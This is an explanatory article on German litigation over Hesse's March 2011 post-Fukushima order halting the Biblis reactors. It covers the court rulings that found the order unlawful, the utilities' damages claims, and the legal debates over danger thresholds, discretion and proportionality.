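# Court rulings on the Biblis shutdown order and the utilities' damages claims

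## The 2011 order to shut down Biblis and the law behind it

The Biblis cases are a series of German lawsuits over the temporary closure of a nuclear power station in March 2011. On 18 March, a week after the accident at Fukushima Daiichi in Japan, the environment ministry of the state of Hesse ordered the utility RWE to keep both reactors at Biblis out of operation for three months. RWE complied but sued, and the Hessian Administrative Court held in February 2013 that the ministry had acted unlawfully. The Federal Administrative Court let that ruling stand in December. Other states had closed reactors belonging to the utilities E.ON and EnBW in the same week as the Biblis order. The three companies claimed about 880 million euros in damages from the federal and state governments. E.ON and EnBW lost at first instance in 2016, and that December the operators announced that they would withdraw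 their suits.

### The week after Fukushima

Biblis lies on the Rhine in southern Hesse. RWE Power AG, a subsidiary of what was then Germany's second-largest power company, ran its two reactors, Biblis A and Biblis B. Both had gone into service before the end of 1980 and were among the oldest of the country's 17 reactors. RWE said it had spent 1.4 billion euros modernising them. Under the Atomic Energy Act, a reactor loses its right to produce power once it has generated a fixed quantity of electricity, listed for each plant in an annex to the Act. In December 2010 parliament had extended the reactors' permitted operating lives by raising these quantities, though by less for older plants.

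The earthquake and tsunami struck Fukushima on 11 March 2011. On 14 March Chancellor Angela Merkel announced a safety review of all German reactors and a three-month suspension of the lifetime extension, which she called a moratorium. The next day, alongside the premiers of five states, she announced that the seven oldest reactors would go offline during the review.

It was not obvious what kind of legal act this was. The federal parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, addressed the question in *„Moratorium“ der Verlängerung der Laufzeit von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), a paper it finished on 22 March. The service concluded that a cabinet decision cannot suspend a statute, because Article 20(3) of the Basic Law, Germany's constitution, binds the executive to existing law. Only a constitutional court may suspend a statute. But the chancellor's announcement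 could also be understood as referring to orders against individual reactors under supervisory powers already in the Atomic Energy Act. Merkel gave that interpretation before parliament on 17 March, when she also turned down an opposition offer to pass a shutdown law the following week.

By then the first state orders had gone out. EnBW took two reactors in Baden-Württemberg off the grid on 16 March, and E.ON shut one in Bavaria on the 17th and one in Lower Saxony on the 18th. The fullest account of events in Hesse is the Hessischer Landtag's *Bericht des Untersuchungsausschusses 19/1* (2016), the report of a committee of inquiry that the state parliament set up in 2014. According to the committee, the ministry faxed its orders to RWE at 12:51 on 18 March, and Biblis A was off the grid by 22:21.

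The ministry issued two orders because the reactors were in different states. Biblis A was running, so the ministry ordered RWE to shut it down. Biblis B had been down since 25 February for an overhaul, a planned outage for inspection and refuelling, so the ministry barred RWE from restarting it before the three months were up. RWE had planned to finish the overhaul of Biblis B on 22 May and to take Biblis A down for a long overhaul from 17 June 2011 to the end of January 2012. On that schedule, the orders prevented almost exactly three months of operation at Biblis A and a little under four weeks at Biblis B.

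The orders expired on 18 June, a month after the Reactor Safety Commission, an expert body that advises the federal environment ministry, delivered the results of the safety review. RWE had restarted neither reactor by 6 August, when an amendment to the Atomic Energy Act took effect and ended the right to operate them. The amendment closed eight of the 17 reactors permanently and required the other nine to shut by the end of 2022, Power Magazine reported. Parliament therefore closed Biblis permanently, and the moratorium suits concern only the three months that began on 18 March.

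### The power to stop a reactor

Hesse based both orders on section 19(3) of the Atomic Energy Act. Under its first sentence, the supervisory authority may order an operator to end a state of affairs that breaches the Act, regulations made under it, the licence, or a condition the authority later added to the licence. The authority may also order an operator to end a state of affairs from which dangers to life, health or property "may arise" through the effects of ionising radiation. Parliament has not changed this danger clause since it passed the Act in 1959.

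The second sentence lists examples. The authority may prescribe protective measures, have radioactive material stored at a place of its choosing and, under number 3, halt a plant's operation. The halt may be temporary, but it may be permanent only if the operator lacks a required licence, or if the authority has revoked the licence and the revocation has become final.

The supervisory authority is the state's highest competent authority, which in Hesse is the environment ministry. The federal government cannot issue such an order itself, but the states carry out nuclear law under an arrangement called federal commission administration. Under this arrangement, a state acts towards the operator in its own name, but the federal environment ministry may give it instructions under Article 85 of the Basic Law. The federal government can also take over the decision-making competence, the power to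 decide the substance of a case, and leave the state only to sign and deliver the result. Hesse issued its orders after a letter from the federal ministry dated 16 March, and the two governments later disagreed about whose decision it had been.

RWE held valid licences for both reactors and nobody had alleged a breach, so the legal conditions for the order were met only if there was a danger. In German police law, from which the term comes, a danger exists when events, if nothing interrupts them, will probably injure something the law protects. The graver the possible harm, the less likely it has to be. In March 2011 it was unsettled whether section 19(3) also covers a suspicion of danger, meaning well-founded uncertainty about whether harm could occur at all. Legal scholars disagreed, and the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages knew of no ruling on it from the highest courts.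 It was also disputed whether an authority needs new facts before it may step in, or whether a new view of old facts is enough.

The research service was firmer on other points. An authority must examine each reactor individually and bears the burden of showing that the conditions for a shutdown exist. Because section 19(3) is a "may" provision, the authority has discretion over whether to act and what to order, and it must use that discretion. An authority that never weighs the choice commits a separate legal error, which German lawyers call a failure to exercise discretion.

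According to the service, authorities most often use a temporary shutdown to gain time to check whether a plant needs new conditions or should lose its licence. The governments gave a similar reason in 2011. A state that revokes a licence generally owes the operator compensation under section 18 of the Act. The Act contains no such rule for a temporary halt under section 19(3), so an operator that wants payment for three lost months has to show that the state did something wrong.

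### What the ministry wrote

In its order for Biblis A, the ministry directed RWE to stop power operation immediately for three months and gave its reasons in a few paragraphs. It wrote that a suspicion of danger is enough for a temporary shutdown, and that in nuclear law such a suspicion exists as soon as well-founded uncertainties make it impossible to rule out damage completely. After the events in Japan, it explained, the authorities had to check whether scenarios they had not previously considered called for a new assessment. This question arose especially with older plants because it depended on what their designers had allowed for. The federal government and the premiers had therefore decided to take these plants offline during the review as a matter of "utmost precaution". The ministry added that its federal counterpart had demanded that the states act uniformly and had named section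 19(3) as the legal basis.

The ministry's reasons for the shutdown would have applied equally to any of the seven plants. It cited no defect in the Biblis reactor and no earthquake or flood hazard at the site. It also did not compare the shutdown with a milder measure or weigh the public interest against RWE's. The Hessian court later objected to both omissions.

The ministry also explained why it had not held a hearing. Under section 28 of Hesse's Administrative Procedure Act, an authority must normally let a person comment on the facts that matter for a decision before it interferes with that person's rights. The law allows exceptions, including for urgent cases, but the ministry did not plead urgency. It wrote that a formal hearing did not appear necessary because RWE already knew the main contents of the order and had commented on them in the media.

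The order ended with the usual notice that RWE had one month to sue, but the ministry did not direct immediate enforcement. In German administrative law, a suit against an order normally has suspensive effect, which means that the order stops binding the claimant until the court has decided. An authority that wants compliance in the meantime must separately direct that the order applies at once and explain why the public interest requires immediate compliance. Hesse had agreed with the federal ministry to delay this step until an operator sued.

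RWE sued on 1 April 2011. The ministry wrote to the company the same day, conceding that the suit had suspensive effect and that power operation of Biblis A was legally possible. It required RWE to give notice before heating the primary circuit, the reactor's main cooling loop, and said it intended to order immediate enforcement if RWE decided to restart. RWE took no steps to restart the reactor, and the ministry never ordered immediate enforcement. In a note of 11 May that the Hessischer Landtag's committee found in the files, ministry officials wrote that Biblis A was ready to start at short notice and did not need their consent.

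RWE therefore kept the reactor idle for eleven weeks, although it was, for the time being, free to run it. The German broadcaster DW's *Nuclear standoff* (2011) put the cost of the idle plant at up to 1 million euros a day. The order was not in force for most of the period, which complicates any attempt to hold the state responsible for that loss, although RWE still faced the threat of a second, enforceable order.

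### Two sets of courts

A German company in RWE's position has to go to court twice, because administrative courts decide whether an order was lawful and civil courts decide whether the state owes damages for it. World Nuclear News reported in *Court rules Biblis closure unlawful* that the 2013 judgment dealt only with the legality of the closure.

Disputes over nuclear power stations skip the lowest administrative court and begin at the state's higher administrative court, here the Hessian Administrative Court in Kassel. The losing side can appeal on points of law to the Federal Administrative Court in Leipzig, but only with permission. If the Kassel court refuses permission, as it did in this case, the losing side can challenge the refusal in the Leipzig court.

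RWE first asked the court in Kassel to annul the orders. The orders no longer applied after 18 June 2011, so the company instead sought a declaration after expiry, a finding that they had been unlawful. A claimant must need such a declaration for a further purpose, and RWE said it needed one to sue for damages. In July 2012 the court accepted this because RWE seriously intended to bring such a suit and the suit was not obviously hopeless.

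The damages claims rest on state liability under section 839 of the Civil Code and Article 34 of the Basic Law. A public body must pay for the harm that results when one of its officials culpably breaches a duty owed to the injured party. The constitutional lawyer Joachim Wieland, in *Verfassungsfragen der Energiewende*, concluded on this basis that RWE had a claim against Hesse. Besides showing that the order was unlawful, the claimant must establish fault and show that the breach caused its loss. Section 839(3) also in effect requires the claimant to challenge the order first, because a party that could have averted the harm by a legal remedy, and culpably failed to use it, receives no damages.

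DW reported that E.ON had already decided against legal action over the moratorium when RWE filed its suit. As of 11 April, according to the federal environment ministry, RWE was the only operator in the country to have sued. RWE could therefore go to the civil courts with a final judgment that the orders against it were unlawful, which E.ON and EnBW did not have.

RWE brought its damages suit in August 2014 at the regional court in Essen, against both Hesse and the Federal Republic, for about 235 million euros. The proceedings on both tracks lasted from April 2011 to December 2016:

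| Date | Court | Step |
|---|---|---|
| 1 April 2011 | Hessian Administrative Court, Kassel | RWE sues to annul both orders (cases 6 C 824/11.T and 6 C 825/11.T) |
| 4 July 2012 | Hessian Administrative Court | Interim judgments: RWE may seek a declaration after expiry |
| 27 February 2013 | Hessian Administrative Court | Judgments: both orders were unlawful |
| 20 December 2013 | Federal Administrative Court, Leipzig | The court rejects Hesse's complaints against the refusal of leave to appeal (7 B 18/13 and 7 B 19/13); the decisions become public in January 2014 |
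| 25 August 2014 | Regional court, Essen | RWE sues Hesse and the Federal Republic for damages |
| 2014 | Regional courts, Hanover and Bonn | E.ON sues for damages in Hanover, EnBW in Bonn |
| April 2016 | Regional court, Bonn | The court dismisses EnBW's claim |
| July 2016 | Regional court, Hanover | The court dismisses E.ON's claim |
| December 2016 | Civil courts | The operators announce that they will withdraw the moratorium suits |

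## What RWE, the governments and the critics of nuclear power argued

RWE argued that the state had closed its Biblis reactors without a legal basis and owed it damages. Hesse and the federal government defended the closure as a precaution. Some critics of nuclear power also faulted the orders, but because they thought the ministries had good reasons for the closure and failed to use them. The television programme Monitor alleged that this failure was deliberate. Another view was that even if the orders were unlawful, RWE had gone along with them and could not claim damages.

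### The order was unlawful, so the state must pay

RWE objected to having to stop the reactors during the safety review, not to the review itself. When it sued on 1 April 2011, it said that a close analysis of the Japanese accident was necessary and that the suit protected its shareholders' interests. After shutting Biblis A, the company had said that both units met Germany's strict rules and that nothing at the site had changed since the earthquake in Japan.

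Like the industry, Schulze (2011) made the legal side of this argument in *Rechtsfragen zum „Atom-Moratorium“ der Bundesregierung*, written for the Öko-Institut, an environmental research institute with roots in the anti-nuclear movement. He accepted the governments' view that a suspicion of danger is enough under section 19(3), but argued that the suspicion must concern a particular plant. There must be signs that running that reactor would exceed the residual risk, the small risk that the law expects the public to accept. No ministry had made that assessment for any of the seven plants.

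Schulze argued that an authority could act if Fukushima had revealed a previously unknown weakness. If it had not, the ministries were lowering the level of risk they would accept, which only parliament or the government may do, by statute or regulation. He also objected to the choice of plants. Age would be a fair criterion only if the older reactors had the weakness and the newer ones did not. Otherwise the state was treating like cases differently, which Article 3 of the Basic Law forbids.

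His last objection was that a shutdown would not remove the danger. A reactor still needs cooling, and therefore a secure power supply, after it has stopped. The reactors at Fukushima had already stopped when they lost their cooling.

Hans-Jürgen Papier, a former president of the Federal Constitutional Court, also said that the governments had no legal basis for the moratorium. According to *German nuclear shutdown unlawful*, an article in the trade publication World Nuclear News, the states had carried out Merkel's decisions without consultation or independent regulatory advice on the plants' safety.

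To win damages, the operators also had to show fault. Wieland argued that the ministry had been at least grossly negligent, and had perhaps knowingly accepted that it was breaking the law. The Hessian court had found that the ministry had held no hearing, had lacked a sufficient basis in the statute, had not exercised its discretion and had acted disproportionately. Wieland argued that these errors were so obvious that the trained staff of a state's highest authority could not have missed them. He saw only a political explanation, which was that the governments wanted a moratorium and pushed it through without regard to the rule of law.

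The degree of fault matters because Article 34 of the Basic Law allows the state to recover damages from an official who acted intentionally or with gross negligence. Wieland therefore asked whether Hesse could reclaim the money from its environment minister. He also considered the possibility that the federal ministry had instructed Hesse to issue the order. In that case, Hesse might have had a duty to challenge such a plainly unlawful instruction in the Federal Constitutional Court. It might also be able to recover its costs from the federal government, since Article 104a(5) makes the federation and the states liable to each other for proper administration. The published judgments did not settle whether Hesse had received such an instruction.

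In the same article, Wieland argued that the 2011 phase-out law was constitutional and that parliament could even have ended nuclear generation immediately. The constitution leaves it to parliament to judge how much residual risk is tolerable, and he thought the possibility of a deliberate aircraft crash justified changing that judgment. He therefore accepted that parliament could close reactors permanently for reasons that did not entitle a ministry to close one for three months.

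The operators wanted more than compensation for the three months. Clean Energy Wire's *Legal disputes over the nuclear phase-out* reports that in their suits over the phase-out they sought payment for lost earnings and for investments they had made when nuclear power still seemed to have a future in Germany.

### The order was a justified precaution

The governments agreed with RWE that the reactors were safe by the existing rules. Norbert Röttgen, the federal environment minister in 2011, told the Hessischer Landtag's committee of inquiry that he had always assumed so. In his view, Fukushima had raised only the question of whether the premises behind those rules had to change, and until experts had answered it, the authorities could not rule out harm. The federal government argued that Section 19(3) allowed the authorities to act on such doubts because it requires no concrete danger and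 permits the utmost precaution.

The most complete version of this argument is in a draft letter to the states that the federal environment ministry never sent. Officials in the unit that supervised nuclear power plants wrote it in the days after the meeting of 15 March. They reasoned as follows:

1. The Japanese plants had a safety level comparable to that of German ones, and the accident had involved events that experts did not expect within a plant's lifetime. The authorities might therefore have underestimated such risks in Germany too.
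2. They had to assume that their standards for earthquakes and floods were inadequate. They also had to examine combinations of events, emergency power during a long failure of outside infrastructure, and aircraft crashes, whether accidental or terrorist.
3. They could not do this work in a few days, and the operation of the plants was what created the hazard. Only a halt would therefore do in the meantime, even if inspectors could have examined a running reactor.
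4. The halt could be limited to the older plants because parliament had drawn the same line when it extended the reactors' operating lives in December 2010.

Gerald Hennenhöfer, who headed the ministry's reactor safety department, used a much shorter text from another unit. In March 2015 the federal government defended that text in *Zur Rolle der Bundesregierung bei der vorübergehenden Abschaltung deutscher Alt-Atomkraftwerke* (Deutscher Bundestag, 2015), its answer to questions from Green members of parliament. The government cited the need for utmost precaution at the time, the short duration of the closures, the additional checks by the Reactor Safety Commission and the statutory distinction between older and newer plants.

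The federal and Hessian governments disagreed over who was responsible for the precautionary shutdown. The federal government told the Deutscher Bundestag that it had only sent the states a drafting aid, at their request, and that the states had issued the orders on their own responsibility. Volker Bouffier, the premier of Hesse, told the committee that the states had only carried out a federal decision. He said the federal government had not needed to issue a formal instruction because every state agreed.

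### Good grounds existed, but the ministries left them out

Peter Becker, a lawyer who had taken part in several proceedings over the earthquake risk at Biblis, thought the ministries had not used their best arguments. In an editorial for the energy law journal ZNER, Becker (2013) wrote that the real reason for closing the old reactors was their inadequate protection against a terrorist aircraft crash. Investigators had finished studying this risk in 2002, with Biblis B as one of their reference plants. Neither the federal letter nor Hesse's orders used the results or mentioned the earthquake hazard, which had long been a main point of dispute at the site.

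Becker found the silence about one court ruling especially odd. In April 2008 the Federal Administrative Court ruled on the interim store for nuclear waste at Brunsbüttel in northern Germany. By Becker's account, the court allowed residents to sue because inadequate protection against a terrorist aircraft crash gave rise to a suspicion of danger. The ministries relied on the same legal ground in 2011, when they said they had to examine scenarios they had not previously considered. The highest administrative court had already accepted the aircraft crash scenario.

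Becker named Hennenhöfer as the author of the federal letter and noted that he had sharply attacked the ruling in an essay published in 2010. Becker asked whether the order was meant to contain a flaw that would make it fail, but offered no evidence of intent.

The Greens in Hesse were also unhappy with the order, although they shared its aim. On 18 March 2011 they had called for Biblis to close at once and for good. The day after the Hessian court's judgment in February 2013, Dorn (2013), in *Moratorium für Atomkraftwerk Biblis vom März 2011 war rechtswidrig*, asked the state government why it had not properly heard RWE or exercised its discretion. She also asked whether the government had pressed for a clear federal instruction that would have protected Hesse from damages claims. Another question concerned the lawyer who represented Hesse in court, who had said in a newspaper in March 2011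 that the state must pay appropriate compensation when it temporarily limits the use of property, and that this protection covered nuclear power stations.

Monitor, a current affairs programme on the public broadcaster ARD, went further in two broadcasts on 15 January and 5 February 2015. The second broadcast's title said that politicians had paved the way for the nuclear companies' claims. According to the Hessischer Landtag's committee, Monitor alleged that the federal ministry had deliberately kept its reasons very short to give the companies a better chance in later damages suits. Monitor also asked whether Hennenhöfer had sidelined the unit responsible for supervising the plants.

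Both men at the top of the ministry's chain of command for reactor safety rejected the allegation before the committee. Hennenhöfer called it character assassination, and Röttgen called the idea of collusion completely absurd. They answered the complaint about missing safety grounds by asking why former officials had not acted while in charge if they had known of serious defects at Biblis. Hennenhöfer had used a formal federal instruction in an earlier term of office to stop Hesse from closing the plant.

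In a more bureaucratic denial, the federal government told the Bundestag that the supervisory unit had helped prepare the letter, and that the legal unit had drafted it because it concerned the interpretation of the Atomic Energy Act. The government said the ministry's files contained no opinion that other reasons would have made the orders more secure. It also said it had found no record of meetings between the ministry's leadership and the companies in that period, although the official calendars no longer existed. It did not directly address the suggestion of collusion that the questioners made in their introduction.

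Gerrit Niehaus, who headed the supervisory unit, gave the committee a different account. He said that his superiors had knowingly drafted an unlawful order, but he did not claim that they wanted to help the companies win damages. He recalled Hennenhöfer telling him that the government wanted to present the closures as a political decision because it did not want to contradict the assurance it had given the world days earlier that German reactors were safe. Niehaus assumed that the officials had expected no lawsuits because they thought the companies agreed to the closures and needed an order only to shut the reactors without, for instance, a shareholders' resolution.

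### The order was unlawful, but the operators accepted it

If the companies had agreed to the closures, their claim to damages was weak, even if the orders were unlawful. This argument rests on the duty to challenge the orders before claiming damages.

Guntram Finke, a senior official in Hesse's environment ministry, told the Hessischer Landtag's committee that a two-line suit would have been enough and Biblis A could have kept running. He said that shortly before the orders went out, he asked the plant's manager whether RWE would shut the reactor down or go to court. The manager replied that the company had no plans to sue. Lucia Puttrich, the state's environment minister, remembered RWE as consistently cooperative and said she had seen no sign of a damages claim.

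RWE's behaviour after it sued strengthens the argument. On 1 April the company announced that it was making no preparations to restart Biblis A, but within hours it withdrew the statement and said instead that the question of a restart would not arise if the state ordered immediate enforcement. On 6 June its chief executive, Jürgen Großmann, wrote to Bouffier to ask when he could expect a letter saying that Hesse would prevent a restart of Biblis B. On this view, RWE was asking the state for a prohibition and could not then seek damages from it for the consequences.

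Becker also doubted that the order had cost RWE any revenue from Biblis B, because, according to the state, the reactor's overhaul ran past its planned end and lasted until the order expired.

Großmann told the committee that RWE had always wanted to run Biblis A for as long as it had a licence. Filing the suit had taken two weeks because lawyers had to prepare it and the board had to approve it, while protesters were trying to get onto the site. He said a reactor earns money only after days or weeks of stable operation, so starting one that the state would promptly stop again made no economic sense. He had asked for written confirmation to gain legal certainty and protect the company against its shareholders. But when members asked why RWE had left Biblis A idle after filing suit, he said he could not comment.

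RWE also used the lack of immediate enforcement as an argument against the state. On 1 April, the company said that if Hesse did not order immediate enforcement, it would have to assume that the government saw no danger.

### Where the positions part

The disagreement comes down to four points:

- **The evidence of danger.** The operators required a specific defect at Biblis. For the governments, new doubts about the assumptions behind all the older plants were enough. The critics said that evidence about Biblis itself had been available for years.
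- **The hearing.** Hesse stood by the reasons it had given in the order for not holding one. RWE disputed them, though only in a short paragraph of its statement of claim, as one ministry official recalled. An order can be unlawful for lack of a hearing even if the danger was real.
- **The responsible government.** Hesse and the federal government each said that the other had made the decision. For RWE, which sued both, this was mainly a question of who would pay.
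- **The operators' own conduct.** RWE could prove the orders unlawful and still lose its damages claim if a court found that it should have challenged them sooner or restarted the reactor.

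## Whether the Fukushima accident justified closing Biblis

On 27 February 2013 the Hessian Administrative Court held that the accident in Japan had not entitled the environment ministry to close Biblis. According to the Hessischer Landtag's committee, the ministry's failure to hold a hearing was enough on its own to make the orders unlawful. Its substantive errors, which concerned the conditions of section 19(3), its discretion and proportionality, were also enough on their own. The Federal Administrative Court later let the judgments stand because there had been no hearing, so it did not have to decide whether the Hessian judges were right about the substantive errors.

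### Changed facts and changed opinions

German nuclear law divides possible harm into three levels, which the Federal Administrative Court described in a 1985 case about a reactor planned at Wyhl. The highest is danger in the police-law sense, where harm is sufficiently probable. Next is what the court called a potential for concern, meaning harm that cannot be called probable but still requires precautions in light of current science and technology. The lowest is the residual risk that the public has to accept. A licence applicant must guard against the top two levels. Lawyers disagreed about whether an authority may also act on both once the plant is running.

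*Anordnung der vorübergehenden und endgültigen Einstellung des Betriebs von Kernkraftwerken* (2011), another paper from parliament's research service, the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, collects the arguments. The constitutional lawyer Fritz Ossenbühl wanted to confine section 19(3) to dangers in the police-law sense. Otherwise, he argued, an authority could interfere with a licence at any time by pointing to remote, hypothetical accidents. The higher administrative court of Schleswig-Holstein took the opposite view in 1994, reasoning that licensing and supervision serve the same protective purpose, so the same standard of precaution should govern both. Supporters of this view also relied on the section's wording, which requires only that dangers "may arise". One of them, Alexander Roßnagel, had required an acute threat in 1987 but by 1998 considered a suspicion enough.

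Hesse's ministry relied on the wider reading of the law but, on Wieland's account of the judgment, lost even on that reading. The court first found that no concrete danger had existed when the ministry issued the order. It then considered whether there had been at least a suspicion of danger or a potential for concern, and found the ministry's reasons too vague to establish either. The ministry had assumed that the events in Japan justified at least a redefinition of the risk. In the court's view, an authority cannot close a reactor merely because it wants to redefine a risk or the assumptions behind it. The authority needs concrete evidence that the situation differs from the one in which it granted the licence, and the ministry had none.

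The ministry's experts had seen no reason to close the plant either. On 14 March the department that supervised Biblis recorded that Fukushima had produced no new safety findings about the plant. Guntram Finke, who headed the department, told the Hessischer Landtag's committee that on the morning of 15 March he still saw no need for a shutdown. He thought a safety review was absolutely necessary, but described such reviews as normal practice after an event that exceeds a plant's design limits.

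Mark Weinmeister, then a state secretary in the ministry, said that the new question had been the residual risk, because Japanese safety standards were comparable to German ones. Residual risk is the lowest band, so the ministry came close to conceding that section 19(3) did not apply, unless it could show that some of the residual risk at Biblis now belonged in a higher band.

A good reply to the court is that new knowledge can itself be a new fact. Many of the lawyers cited by the Wissenschaftliche Dienste des Deutschen Bundestages, parliament's research service, require the danger to have changed since the authority granted the licence. At least one of them counts new scientific findings as such a change, even if the plant and its surroundings are the same. Merkel had told parliament that something ruled out by all scientific standards had become possible. The research service thought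 the government might be able to rely on this, although the government itself did not seem to claim a danger based on new facts.

Gerald Hennenhöfer, the federal official in charge of reactor safety, gave the committee a more concrete version of the argument. German experts had long debated how to design the plants against earthquakes. An earthquake had now caused an accident, and his ministry could not rule out that the methods for calculating its effects were wrong, an error that could affect Biblis too. Officials later learned that serious breaches of safety rules had been the actual cause in Japan. That does not refute Hennenhöfer, because an authority has to judge a danger by what it can know at the time. His argument would have connected Fukushima with Biblis, but Hesse did not use it in the order.

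### How little evidence is enough

Since the law accepts a lower probability when the possible harm is greater, a very small probability is enough to close a reactor, but it is difficult to say how small. Winter (2013) writes in *The Rise and Fall of Nuclear Energy Use in Germany* that, before Fukushima, the common view was that the probability of a core melt combined with a leak in the containment was below about one in a million per reactor per year. An accident this unlikely counted as residual risk, according to Winter, a law professor who has acted as counsel in nuclear cases.

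At that rate, three months of operation carried a risk of at most one in four million. If Fukushima had shown the estimate to be a hundred times too low, the risk would have been one in 40,000. At DW's figure of up to 1 million euros a day, idling Biblis A for three months cost up to about 90 million euros. To recoup that at those odds, the halt would have had to prevent an accident costing 3.6 trillion euros. If the estimate had been a thousand times too low, preventing an accident costing 360 billion euros would have been enough.

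German courts do not decide nuclear cases by such calculations, and money is a poor measure of lives. Still, the result depends almost entirely on how much the accident should have changed the estimate for Biblis, which the ministry did not address. It wrote only that it could not completely rule out damage, which is always true of any reactor.

The constitution provides a better argument for a low threshold. As Wieland explains, the Federal Constitutional Court has held that even a remote probability of nuclear danger triggers the legislature's duty to protect life and health. The state may license a reactor only if harm to life or health is practically impossible by the standards of science and technology, and it must act if that is no longer the case. On this view, a court that requires proof of changed facts before a ministry can act gives residents less protection than the constitution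 guarantees.

The weakness of this argument is that it infers a ministry's powers from parliament's duties. In 2011, Walter Frenz cited a judicial statement that nuclear law depends largely on drawing conclusions about future accidents from past ones. Schulze replied that the decision Frenz cited concerned the legislature, not the executive. The Constitutional Court has since confirmed that parliament has wide freedom here. In its judgment on the phase-out, it found the 2011 statute largely compatible with the Basic Law (headnotes in Bundesverfassungsgericht, *Leitsätze zum Urteil des Ersten Senats vom 6. Dezember 2016*, 2016). A ministry, however, still needs a ground that the existing statute recognises.

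One could also object that the Hessian court owed the ministry more deference. In a 1997 case about Biblis A, another panel of the same court ruled that the nuclear authority has the prerogative to identify and assess dangers, even in proceedings to revoke a licence. Residents quoted this ruling in their statement of claim in a later suit over Biblis, which is available from IPPNW, an organisation of doctors opposed to nuclear weapons and nuclear power. Bavaria's higher administrative court (VGH München) took a similar view of licensing in *Verpflichtungsklage auf Rücknahme/Widerruf einer atomrechtlichen Aufbewahrungsgenehmigung für Kernbrennstoffe in Transport- und Lagerbehältern* (2024), where it left the assessment of risk primarily to the authority that licenses the storage of nuclear fuel.

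But judges can defer only to an assessment that has been made, and Hesse's ministry had not assessed Biblis. Winter notes that the Federal Administrative Court affirmed the authority's burden of proof in 1997. Deference is compatible with that burden, because the authority must first produce an assessment of the plant, which the court should then be slow to replace with its own.

Schulze proposed a threshold that requires no probability figure and is based on the design-basis accident, which a plant must be able to control. If it is certain that the plant could not control such an accident, there is a danger. If there is no proof that it could, there is a suspicion of danger, and the authority may step in. The standard is current science and technology, even for old plants, although they need not comply with every technical rule written since they were built. Under this test, the ministry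 would have had to name an accident and the gap in the proof that the plant could control it, but not show that the accident was likely.

The Hessian court may have asked for more than this, depending on what it meant by concrete evidence of a changed situation. If it meant a physical change at the plant or the site, the threshold was too high, because an authority could not act on a design fault that came to light only when a similar reactor failed abroad. If new knowledge about an existing plant also counts, the threshold was reasonable. The ministry did not meet the threshold on either reading because it had identified no weakness.

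A second court, the regional court in Bonn, took the same view of a nearly identical order against EnBW. Baden-Württemberg's ministry had largely copied that order from the federal letter. The court held that the age of the plants and a mere reassessment of risk after Fukushima did not sufficiently show a specific possibility of damage (Lang and Lang 2016, *EnBW*). Neither court had to rule on an order with reasons specific to one reactor.

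### The choice that the ministry left to others

Even if there had been a danger, the ministry would have had to use its discretion over whether and how to intervene at Biblis. In its order, the ministry instead cited the decision of the federal government and the state premiers. The Hessian court replied that neither had the authority to decide on a shutdown order. Because the court found none of the ministry's own reasoning in the order, it held that the ministry had completely failed to exercise its discretion.

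The committee's evidence supports this finding. Merkel explained on 15 March that suspending the lifetime extension alone would have taken only one reactor, Neckarwestheim 1, off the grid. Biblis A, she said, had enough of its old electricity allowance left to run until about June. The government had therefore re-examined the law and chosen to issue safety orders for all the older plants. On the evening of 14 March, Hesse's ministers had believed that Biblis was not affected. Lucia Puttrich, the state's environment minister, had planned to have Biblis A reviewed during its overhaul in June.

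Hessian witnesses told the committee that the federal government had left them nothing to decide. Karin Gätcke, who ran the premier's office, summed up the federal position as "eat or die". Thomas Schäfer, the finance minister, said one state could not have studied the matter for four weeks while another held a six-week hearing. They said this to show that the federal government was responsible, but their testimony also confirms that Hesse never considered for itself whether to close Biblis.

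Their account raises a serious objection to the court's reasoning. If the federal government had taken over the authority to decide, Hesse would have had no discretion, and the judges would have had to ask whether the federal ministry had weighed the matter. Hesse and the federal government dispute whether this transfer took place. The order itself, however, cited a political agreement and a federal demand for uniform action, neither of which is a formal transfer of the decision.

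The federal ministry had not considered Biblis on its own either. Norbert Röttgen, the federal environment minister, told the committee that his officials had discussed the limits of section 19(3) and possible alternatives to it. They had chosen the plants as a group, reasoning that the safety assumptions behind older designs were more likely to be out of date. That is a reason to examine older plants first, but it does not establish that each of them had to stop operating.

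The ministry could also argue that the danger left it no choice. Schulze notes that an authority's discretion can shrink to a single lawful course, and it must then act. This might excuse a ministry that did not weigh whether to intervene. But the danger must be serious enough to rule out every other course, and Hesse's experts had just reported that they saw no urgent need to act.

### Three months against a valid licence

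A measure is proportionate if it suits its purpose, no milder measure would work equally well, and its burden is reasonable relative to its benefit. According to Wieland, the court found that the ministry, which had cited utmost precaution, had not examined any of these three points. The ministry had also not shown why the public interest, or the interests of other people affected, should as an exception outweigh the protection that a valid licence gives.

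This protection is also financial. Winter explains that an authority can order improvements to a licensed plant when safety technology or scientific knowledge advances. The operator pays if the plant itself has become a significant danger. Otherwise the state must compensate the operator, and because a significant danger is hard to prove, the authority usually risks having to pay. A temporary halt under section 19(3) costs the state nothing. If a general change of opinion were enough to justify a halt, a ministry could use this section to avoid compensation it might owe under others, which is a strong reason to read the power narrowly.

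The shutdown reduced the risk, though it did not remove it, and so was more suitable than some critics allowed. Schulze had objected that a stopped reactor still needs cooling. However, the heat from its fuel falls below one per cent of full power within about a day. If cooling fails after a reactor has been idle for weeks, operators have far more time to restore it than they had at Fukushima, where the tsunami cut off the emergency power less than an hour after the reactors had stopped.

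Schulze reports a different objection from the industry lawyer Manfred Rebentisch. If there is only a suspicion, police law normally permits only measures to investigate it, and a shutdown is not such a measure. Merkel had said that the review was so extensive that experts could best carry it out on the older reactors while they were not running. But the review covered all of Germany's reactors, and the newer ones did not have to shut down for it.

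Whether a milder measure would have been enough depends on the reactor. For Biblis A, the milder option was Puttrich's plan to wait for the overhaul. It would have cost RWE almost nothing, since the reactor was due to stop on 17 June anyway. But it would also have let Biblis A run during the three months in which the governments said they could not rule out harm, so it was an adequate substitute only if there was no real suspicion of harm.

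The ministry had no urgent reason to prohibit the restart of Biblis B on 18 March, because RWE did not plan to finish the overhaul until 22 May. It could have spent two months hearing the company and studying the plant before deciding.

The halt's short duration supports the state's case, since three months of lost production matter little compared with a contaminated Rhine valley. But on 14 March, before the review had begun, Röttgen said he did not expect the affected reactors to return to the grid, which makes it harder to defend the halt as a brief pause whose outcome was still open.

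One weakness in the court's reasoning on proportionality is that it partly repeats the finding on discretion. A ministry that does not weigh the alternatives makes an error in how it decides, but the measure it chooses may still be proportionate. If there had been a well-founded suspicion about Biblis A, three months without power production might have been a reasonable burden.

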